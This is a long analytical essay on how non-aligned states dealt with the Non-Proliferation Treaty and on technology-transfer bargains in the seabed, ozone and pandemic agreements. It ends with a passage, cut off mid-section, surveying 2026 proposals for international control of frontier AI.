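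**Article VI**, the nuclear powers' side of the bargain, commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general disarmament. It sets no deadline for results and provides for no inspectors. Myrdal herself thought governments could hardly accept a legal duty to reach an agreement, rather than just to negotiate. The NAM has since pressed for a single treaty with a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. At the event summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Debating Disarmament* (2012), the political scientist Harald Müller discussed that demand and argued that feelings of injustice influence the movement's dealings with the nuclear powers.

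A state's breach of Article III can therefore end up before the UN Security Council, while neglect of Article VI mostly draws criticism in speeches. The two duties differ so much in precision that the treaty hardly provides the balance resolution 2028 had required. It still offered far more than the American draft of 1965.

### The vote of 1968 and who joined

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) shows that the movement was divided. Of the 46 UN members that had been full participants in the NAM's previous summit, in Cairo in 1964, 29 voted in favour, 13 abstained, and Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Cambodia did not vote.

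Some of the opposition was about issues other than nuclear weapons. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs found the most resistance among black African states, most of which wanted to postpone the debate. It attributed this to their anger over South West Africa (now Namibia), which South Africa still ruled, and over the great powers' attitude to the territory. In the end, 13 of these states joined Nigeria and Ethiopia in supporting the resolution, while 12 still planned to abstain. Egypt, which had criticised the drafts in Geneva, co-sponsored the resolution.

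The treaty took effect in 1970, and all but one of the 16 NAM members that had abstained or voted against it eventually joined. Saudi Arabia did so in 1988, Tanzania and Zambia in 1991, Algeria in 1995 and Cuba in 2002. The exception was India. Pakistan, which had voted in favour but did not yet belong to the movement, never signed. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Sudan, independent since 2011, had not joined by 2025.

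### India's case against the treaty

India publicly objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers go on building weapons ("vertical proliferation"), did not tie non-proliferation firmly to disarmament, hampered peaceful uses, and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, quotes Indian diplomats speaking of "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly". The diplomats also argued that the text did not conform to resolution 2028.

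India lost a border war to China in 1962. According to IDSA, some Indians began calling for a bomb of their own after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, and India's delegation set out a new position in Geneva. It covered the security of states without nuclear weapons as well as equality and disarmament.

In secret papers from April 1968, M. A. Husain, India's ambassador to the Geneva committee, assessed these arguments for the government (Husain 1968, in *NPT and Security Assurances*). He advised that India could keep using the argument about vertical proliferation, but said its stance was "purely tactical" and convinced few people. He also thought India's distinction between peaceful and military nuclear explosions "scientifically untenable". He saw little to gain from demanding equal inspections, because a nuclear power could hide anything it liked inside its weapons programme.

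Husain advised that India could not decently oppose other countries' proposals to improve the disarmament clauses, so it should welcome them and then explain that they did not go far enough. P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, adopted the same tactic in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968), adding that it was "safe to predict" the proposals would fall short. He also told the delegation not to mention Pakistan or lead any move for delay.

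So the Indian government had decided not to sign before it knew what the final text would be, and fixing one or two of the clauses it objected to would probably not have changed that decision. The complaint about inequality need not have been a pretext, since Haksar also made it in private, where he recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal. But he gave almost as much attention to China, a hostile neighbour that would not be joining. India would still have faced a Chinese bomb even if the treaty had treated all its members equally.

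India tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, restated the old objection in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), writing that India could not accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". In *India and the NPT* (2010), the American non-proliferation specialist Weiss says India followed a dual-track strategy, building weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory and calling for disarmament.

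### The suppliers' group

India first exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to IDSA's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the treaty's supporters did not accept this description, and their relations with India deteriorated sharply.

The test convinced exporters that the treaty's controls were too weak. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines listing items they would sell only under safeguards. They also agreed to show restraint, even toward NPT members, in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel.

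Non-aligned states objected that the exporters' new condition undercut Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had given up nuclear weapons and opened their facilities to inspectors, and in return the treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment. A few exporters had then met in private and added a condition that no developing country had helped negotiate. One of those exporters, France, had not joined the treaty.

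The suppliers had a decent legal answer. Article IV specifies no quantity or equipment, so it doesn't oblige a government to sell a particular plant to a particular buyer. Article I also forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries build weapons. But a clause that lets the seller withhold the most valuable items indefinitely is of little use to the buyer. The NAM's legal claim was weaker than the suppliers', but I think most fair readers of the bargain would find its political claim reasonable.

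In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped major nuclear sales to any non-nuclear state that did not accept inspections of all its facilities. This partly met a complaint from members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that states outside it could buy reactors on easier terms. The group has since grown to 48 members. Two of them, South Africa and Belarus, are NAM members, and three others, Brazil, Kazakhstan and Mexico, are NAM observers.

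### The extension of 1995

Article X of the treaty required its members to decide after 25 years, by majority vote, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Non-aligned states made up more than half of the members, so when the conference opened in New York in April 1995, they had more leverage than at any time since 1968.

Non-aligned states were divided at the 1995 conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and several others wanted to extend it for renewable periods of 25 years, which would have let them renegotiate its terms in 2020. NAM ministers met in Bandung during the conference but could not agree on a common position. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs and had joined the movement only the year before, was willing to accept an indefinite extension alongside stronger reviews and a set of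 disarmament principles. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for an indefinite extension, which was already a majority of the treaty's members.

Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, put together a package that the conference adopted without a vote. The treaty became permanent. In return, members agreed to more thorough reviews, a test-ban treaty by the end of 1996, early talks on ending the production of bomb material, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states had insisted on the resolution because Israel had not joined the treaty.

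The extension took effect at once, but the other promises were not fully carried out. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Talks on bomb material stalled. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposed meeting on the Middle East zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). By then non-aligned states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

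### Should stricter inspections be compulsory?

Iraq had hidden its weapons programme alongside facilities that the IAEA regularly inspected. Ordinary safeguards were good at checking the material a government declared, but much worse at finding what it left out. In 1997 the agency therefore approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must report more activities, such as uranium mining and making enrichment equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

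The NAM holds that each state may decide for itself whether to accept the protocol, and that suppliers should not make it a condition of trade. According to the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, the movement has opposed stronger non-proliferation measures as unfair, unnecessary or too burdensome for developing countries, although its members' views and interests differ. Egypt refuses the protocol while Israel remains outside the NPT. Brazil has also refused, arguing that countries without nuclear weapons have already given up enough.

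Most members have acted quite differently from what the joint statements might suggest. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, including Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The members that did so accepted the inspections for themselves but still opposed making them compulsory for everyone. That position prevailed at the 2010 review conference, where members agreed that adopting the protocol was a sovereign decision but that its terms were binding once a state had adopted it.

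### India's exemption

In 2005 the United States offered to reopen nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors remained outside safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked by consensus, so all 45 members at the time had to agree to waive its 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until India restated its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and the group granted the exemption in September 2008.

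India had thus obtained much of what Article IV promises without having to accept Article II or give up its objection to the treaty. Manmohan Singh, the prime minister who negotiated the deal, continued to call the NPT "unequal and discriminatory", IDSA reports.

The waiver for India set a bad precedent for non-aligned states that had signed the treaty. They had accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites and still faced restrictions on sensitive technology, while India, which had refused to sign and had tested weapons, got an exception. The NAM's treaty members protested at later review conferences, where they meet without India. But South Africa, as a member of the suppliers' group, had consented to the waiver.

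India's behaviour has changed as it has gained access to technology. In November 2024 it abstained on a UN resolution promoting cooperation on peaceful uses of technology, a cause it had long championed. In *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024), India's Permanent Mission to the UN acknowledged developing countries' needs but also pointed to existing non-proliferation obligations. Alvira argues in *Memo from New York* that India benefits from the NPT even as a non-member.

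### Resistance, or membership with demands?

On one reading, the NAM resisted non-proliferation. It fought the suppliers' controls and compulsory inspections, and it often defended members under suspicion. The best-known cases in which the IAEA's board found safeguards violations all involved members of the movement: Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Iran. At the 2026 review conference, the NAM nominated Iran as a vice-president despite lengthy American objections.

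But the movement's members split when they had to vote on a specific case. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and five other NAM members abstained. Egypt, India, Ghana, Sri Lanka and several other members voted in favour. This split fits the argument in Potter and Mukhatzhanova's *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement* (2012) that collective positions coexist with very different national interests. A small group of states has tended to dominate the movement's nuclear politics, so its joint statements can sound more hostile than most of its members are.

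The other reading is that non-aligned states joined the treaty and then used it to demand more from the nuclear powers. Their membership record and choice of methods strongly support this. In 1994 Indonesia, acting for the NAM, sponsored a General Assembly request for the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons. The court concluded in 1996 that states must negotiate on nuclear disarmament in good faith and also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, a stronger duty than Myrdal had thought feasible.

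Non-aligned states also provided much of the support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments adopted in 2017 without the nuclear powers. The treaty preserves the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Futter and Samuel argue that the ban would have been impossible otherwise, because many of its supporters in the Global South would not give up that right.

The recent failures of NPT review conferences are poor evidence for either reading. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each broke down over a single regional issue. Russia caused the 2022 failure by rejecting references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, and Iran refused it. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran also objected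 that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

The second reading is closer to the truth, though it can make the bargain look more persuasive than it was. Most non-aligned states had no prospect of building a bomb in 1968, and they might have signed simply because they gained if their neighbours promised not to build one. The countries with more to give up were harder to convince. Brazil and Argentina joined only in the 1990s, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's facilities. South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons. Articles IV and VI had been on offer to all three for more than twenty years, and India and Pakistan never accepted them.

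## When has access to technology won developing countries over to a treaty?

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to nuclear technology, but in terms too vague to enforce. Negotiators wrote more definite terms for seabed mining, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and influenza viruses and the vaccines made from them. Industrial states forced the mining terms out of the seabed treaty. The ozone terms helped persuade China and India to join. Governments are still arguing over how to extend the influenza terms to other diseases.

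### Seabed mining: a duty to sell

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the ocean floor beyond national waters belong to everyone. Lumps of ore containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie there several kilometres down, and companies from a few rich countries were learning to lift them. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the area and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". The G77 then wanted an international authority to do the mining itself, while industrial states wanted it only to license companies.

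The compromise let both private companies and an international mining company, called the Enterprise, mine the seabed. In 1976 Kissinger offered to help finance the Enterprise and to accept some provisions on technology, provided that private companies had assured access to the seabed. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company applying for a mining site had to divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority would reserve one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

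The Enterprise would have needed equipment to mine its half, so Article 5 of the convention's third annex required every contractor to supply that equipment. The duty was narrower than its critics often suggested. The Enterprise had to pay a fair commercial price, could use the clause only if it failed to find equally good technology on the open market, and would lose the right ten years after it began commercial production.

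But the clause was enforceable. If the Enterprise thought a contractor's price unfair, it could go to binding arbitration, and a contractor that broke its undertakings risked a fine or the loss of its contract. The clause also affected companies that had no contract with the Authority. Before using someone else's specialised equipment, a mining company had to get the owner's written promise to license the same equipment to the Enterprise. A German pump maker, for example, might have had to choose between licensing its design to its customer's competitor and losing the order.

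President Reagan said in January 1982 that the convention should not contain "mandatory transfer of private technology" (Reagan Library, 1982). The conference adopted it anyway on 30 April, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. In July Reagan said that the United States would not sign, and that the states that had voted against or abstained produced more than 60% of the world's output (Reagan Library, 1982). His other objections included the Authority's voting rules and the possibility that amendments could bind the United States without its approval. Britain and West Germany also stayed out, and several industrial states passed seabed mining laws of their own.

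By November 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later. Almost all were developing countries, so the Authority had few members that could mine or fund its work. The UN Secretary-General had been holding talks on a compromise since 1990, and these led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The agreement provides that the old Article 5 "shall not apply", and that the Enterprise and developing countries are to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't find it, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help, as long as this respects intellectual property.

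Germany, Japan and Britain joined within a few years, and the United Nations (1982) convention now has 172 parties, though the United States is still not one of them. *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns*, which argues for American membership, notes that the agreement deleted the technology requirements and contends that it met all of Reagan's objections. Most industrial states thus dropped their opposition once the clauses they objected to were gone, but the US Senate had further reasons for refusing.

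Developing countries did not leave when they lost the clause. The United Nations describes the convention as an attempt at a "just and equitable international economic order" for the oceans, which is close to the language of the NIEO, but the convention also gave most coastal states a more immediate benefit, control over fish, oil and gas up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. Seabed mining was so far from profitable that Reagan himself said demand did not yet justify it, and thirty years after the 1994 agreement the Authority's contractors were still only exploring. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether access to technology persuades developing countries to join a treaty, since they had already joined and stayed without it. It is much better evidence that the owners of a technology will refuse to be forced to sell it.

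### Why India and China held back from the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and used in most refrigerators. They also destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could start cutting ten years later.

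India and China did not sign the Montreal Protocol. One complaint was that it treated countries unequally, because its ceiling on poorer countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was far below what rich countries were already using. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that one developing country's delegate said in London in June 1990 that developing countries were being asked to go 70% lower than developed ones.

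The ceiling was not an immediate problem for India. With about 850 million people, it could have used some 255,000 tonnes a year. Even in the late 1990s it made less than 20,000 tonnes, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*. Cost was a more serious obstacle, because Indian and Chinese factories would have to switch to substitutes that a few Western companies were developing and patenting. Delegates in London warned against letting those companies make "exorbitant profits". One also complained that rich countries had passed laws against exporting the harmful technology, yet claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of the harmless kind.

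Rich countries needed India and China to join the treaty because of how much of the chemicals the two might use later. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told the meeting that the treaty's 60 members already accounted for over 90% of the chemicals' production and use. But India and China, which were still outside it, contained more than a third of humanity. As non-members, they were not bound by the treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. Even at that level, they would together have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, over half of what the whole world used in 1986.

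### The London fund

The London meeting set up an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Industrial countries were to contribute according to the UN's scale for membership dues, with no country paying more than 25%. The United States' share came to $13.3 million a year. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, promised at least $9 million over the three years, and $15 million if other major consumers joined.

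The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the treaty's term for the extra cost of complying. Suppose an Indian refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on a new production line for a different coolant, but would have spent $1 million replacing old machines anyway. The fund would cover the other $2 million. It can also pay for patents, designs, royalties, retraining and the early closure of a plant, minus any savings from the change.

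Under the new Article 10A, governments promised to take "every practicable step" to ensure that substitutes reached developing countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions", but no company had to sell anything. The wording is about as weak as that of the failed technology-transfer code, but developing countries could now have someone else pay for the licence.

They also obtained two protections that the G77 had rarely won elsewhere. The first was equal representation on the fund's executive committee, where developing and industrial countries each got seven of the fourteen seats. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds overall and a majority of each group. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, the same rule covers the full meeting of the parties. The second protection was in the amended Article 5, which states that developing countries' compliance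 "will depend upon" the money and technology arriving. A government that could not comply for lack of them could notify the secretariat, and the other parties could not open non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the problem.

One major contributor agreed to pay on condition that the fund set no precedent for other negotiations. The treaty therefore says that the fund is "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues.

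Alongside the fund, the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from those countries starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They would also ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A government that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers.

### What happened to membership, money and emissions

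As soon as the London meeting adopted the changes, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries but that the new one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend that India sign, and China's delegate made a similar promise. In August the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that the international fund was expected to cover the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined in the first year after London, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

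GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* credits the fund with resolving concerns about fairness that had kept key countries out, and notes that neither China nor India signed until it existed. That is a fair account of those two countries, which had asked for a fund and joined after they got one. But the list of contributions drawn up in London includes 23 developing countries that owed nothing and had already joined without a fund, among them Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. The trade bans also took effect during the same years, so it is hard to know how many of the later members joined because of the fund.

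India's early experience of the fund was disappointing. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million by June 1995, against an expected cost of $2 billion. Development Alternatives later put approvals at about $24 million, against an estimated cost of $1.6 billion. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes an Indian institute that had developed its own process for making a CFC substitute and asked for $2.8 million. The fund's officials deferred the request because the project would build a new plant instead of replacing an old one. According to the article, India could have money only if it spent it on multinationals' technology. The rule did favour buying a proven process over developing one, which was a defect for a government that wanted its own industry.

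The Multilateral Fund's large payments came later. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages. By its own count, its grants now total $4.3 billion for 10,198 projects in 144 developing countries. Pledges to the voluntary Vienna fund of 1979 were far smaller.

Donors have recently become less generous. They provided $540 million for 2021 to 2023 (IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023)) and a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026 (Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024)). In 2025 the United States complained that this was too much (EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*). Before the members met in Kigali in November 2026, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). The Ozone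 Secretariat reported that they got $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier funding. Since so much money was left unspent, slow projects were part of the problem, as well as reluctant donors.

Developing countries largely met their 2010 deadline to stop using CFCs. Overall, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* estimates that the Fund has helped eliminate about 510,000 tonnes of production and use since 1991, weighted by how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.

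Compliance has sometimes lapsed. Scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC after 2012 and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the finding became public. At Kigali, members also discussed why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than governments' reports account for. HFCs warm the climate but do not harm ozone, and the treaty has covered them since 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) found that almost all members had met their initial HFC targets and that HFC use in developing countries had been falling since 2023.

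The Montreal Protocol was an unusually favourable case. Substitutes for CFCs already existed or were close to market, and CFC makers expected to sell the substitutes. Much of the donors' money therefore went to buying products and licences from firms in donor countries. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the fund and the guidelines on technology transfer, but doubts that other agreements can copy it.

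### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For decades, national laboratories had sent their samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's main centres, mostly in rich countries, selected suitable strains and gave them to companies for free.

Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu after its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. By then, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from the virus than any other country. In early 2007, Supari explained the decision publicly. She argued that Indonesia was supplying the raw material for nothing and, in a pandemic, would be among the last to get a vaccine it could hardly afford. The government claimed sovereignty over the virus under the 1992 Convention on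 Biological Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their genetic resources. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians.

Indonesia could do this because the H5N1 strains it was withholding were distinct from those in other countries. A vaccine made from a Vietnamese virus might not have worked well against them. Indonesia, a middle-income country, thus started a negotiation that lasted four years. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 strengthened its argument, because rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance.

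In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in which countries agreed to share samples of influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. The framework is not a treaty, but a company that wants the samples has to sign a binding contract with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list of six, such as giving WHO at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use WHO's influenza laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, a share that came to about $28 million a year.

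The annual payments have mostly arrived, and countries have resumed sharing, although sometimes slowly. WHO expects its contracts to provide over 400 million doses in an influenza pandemic. There has not been one since 2009, so it is unclear whether companies would deliver the doses or governments would let them be exported while their own citizens were waiting.

### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

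COVID-19 vaccines again went to rich countries first, and the influenza framework did not cover them. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against it and 11 had abstained. The United States was leaving WHO and took no part in the final talks.

The agreement applies the influenza bargain to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Technology transfer is on "mutually agreed" terms, which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, though developing countries had wanted something stronger.

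None of this is yet in force. The details belong in an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and received another year. In June WHO published an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), sent jointly from Geneva and Brasília, asking them to help finish the work.

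*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals under negotiation in July, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both called for a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, the use of existing databases and legally binding contracts. They differed over where to hold samples and genetic data, who may pass them on, and when a user starts to owe something in return. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had already submitted their own draft contracts. The dispute over contracts is whether the annex should include complete standard ones or only minimum requirements, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. A company that bargains separately can hold out for easier terms, so developing countries have good reason to want the contract settled first.

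Pathogen samples may no longer give the countries that hold them much leverage. In 2020 companies designed COVID-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had put online, without waiting for the virus itself. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that pathogens are usually available from several sources, and that tracing which company used which sequence may be impossible in practice. He would instead impose the duty to share when a manufacturer applies for permission to sell its product. Governments control that step, but only those with large markets can credibly threaten to refuse approval, because a small country that refused a vaccine during a pandemic would harm its own people most.

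In September, negotiators discussed laboratories, databases and the definition of a pandemic pathogen without reaching consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates nonetheless saw their positions converging. After another round in November, governments repeated their commitment to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

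### What do the cases support?

The table separates the influenza framework from the Pandemic Agreement, because only the framework has been put into practice.

| Agreement | Who held the leverage? | Was transfer compulsory or paid for? | Did the money come? | Did states comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed rules (1982) | Industrial states, whose companies had the technology | A compulsory sale at a commercial price, until 1994 | The Enterprise never bought any technology | Most industrial states stayed out until the duty was gone |
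| Montreal Protocol, as amended in 1990 | China and India, through their future CFC use; rich countries, through trade | Paid for by rich governments | Yes, $4.3 billion in grants, though slowly at first | Largely, with some illegal production |
| Influenza framework (2011) | Countries with new virus strains | Companies that want samples must sign a contract, but can choose some of the terms | Annual payments mostly came; the promised doses are untested | Mostly, with some delays in sharing |
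| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Disputed, since genetic data can replace samples | Technology transfer is voluntary; contracts for sharing products are still under negotiation | Not yet | Not yet in force |

Access to technology changed the outcome when the countries asking for it could withhold something others needed. India and China could have undone the rich countries' CFC cuts, and Indonesia had a virus that nobody else could supply. The G77 had a large majority in the negotiations over seabed technology, but industrial states lost little by staying out of the treaty.

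It also mattered who had to contribute. Industrial states rejected a rule forcing private companies to sell their technology, even at a fair price, but agreed to buy technology for others with public money. Vaccine makers accepted binding duties in return for samples they wanted. In both successful cases, contributors had fixed obligations, set by the UN scale of dues or by contract, while donors to the Vienna fund had none.

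The ozone treaty suggests another condition, that the money should arrive before the obligations become burdensome. India had received very little by 1995, but its first CFC limits didn't take effect until 1999. Without the ten-year delay, India might have had good reason to use its right to plead lack of funds. This is a plausible guess at best, because it rests on only one case.

Three cases can't establish much more, because each had several causes. The ozone fund came with trade bans, and nobody knows whether China would have joined for either one alone. The law of the sea treaty also gave coastal states 200-mile zones. Joining the ozone treaty or sharing viruses helped protect a country's own people, so governments had some reason to cooperate even without payment. In all three negotiations, access was important enough to be written into the text, so they are weak evidence of how often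 developing countries join treaties that offer none. The evidence that access changed minds comes mostly from China, India and Indonesia, all large countries with unusual power to hold out.

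## Who is drafting rules for frontier AI, and what would they do to other states?

By early December 2026, governments had signed declarations and proposed new international bodies, but they had not agreed on a regime for frontier AI. No treaty provided for testing, licensing or slowing frontier models, and no international inspectors could have enforced one. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* described global AI governance as "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding".

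The legally binding rules were national laws and the EU's AI Act. Of these, export controls mattered most to countries without frontier developers, because those countries were much more likely to be refused a sale than to face limits on what they could build.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification,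 and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

None of this is binding. The signatories call the testing mandatory, but they ask companies to do it and name no authority that would compel them. If a model developed in California crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, the proposed institution could call governments to a meeting, but the text doesn't require the developer to stop. It also doesn't specify who would set the threshold or who would vote.

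For states without frontier developers, the most concrete offer is access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". That could help a health ministry decide whether a foreign model is safe to use in its hospitals, but it would not provide the model or the chips to run it. The signatories also say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they propose no measure to prevent this.

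Published counts of the signatories differ slightly. The launch list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. It therefore covers 20 countries, the same number given in the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a count of 21 countries plus the Commission. Either another country had joined the Call, which was still open, or someone had counted Finland twice.

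Five of the 20 countries belong to the NAM: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed. Neither had France, whose absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Unlike the superpowers that wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Call's drafters were therefore asking for rules on companies that mostly operate outside their jurisdiction.

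### Canada's stability board and Britain's G20 plan

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has been pressing for a standing global body on AI. On 3 December his AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that governments needed to set one up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Carney had made the case two weeks earlier at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). He reportedly proposed ways to monitor AI and to share lessons from incidents. He had met China's president, Xi Jinping, the day before, but Canada's summary of that meeting mentions no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

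Canada has not published a membership list or a set of powers for the board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. If Canada copied that model, the new board would have no power to make law, and few non-aligned states would sit on it. Only 5 of the 120 NAM members are represented on the financial board: India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and South Africa.

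Non-members might still have to follow a technology board's standards. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries against many of the standards the financial board promotes, so even governments that didn't help write them have a reason to comply. Something similar could happen if lenders or cloud companies, for example, started asking whether a country met the technology board's standards.

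Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the G20 presidency, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain would take international AI standards to the group in 2027. The African Union has a seat at the G20 and can represent African states collectively, but most other non-aligned states would have no representation there.

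### The Paris declaration

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. Their text is more detailed than the Finnish and Norwegian call, and both governments and companies signed it.

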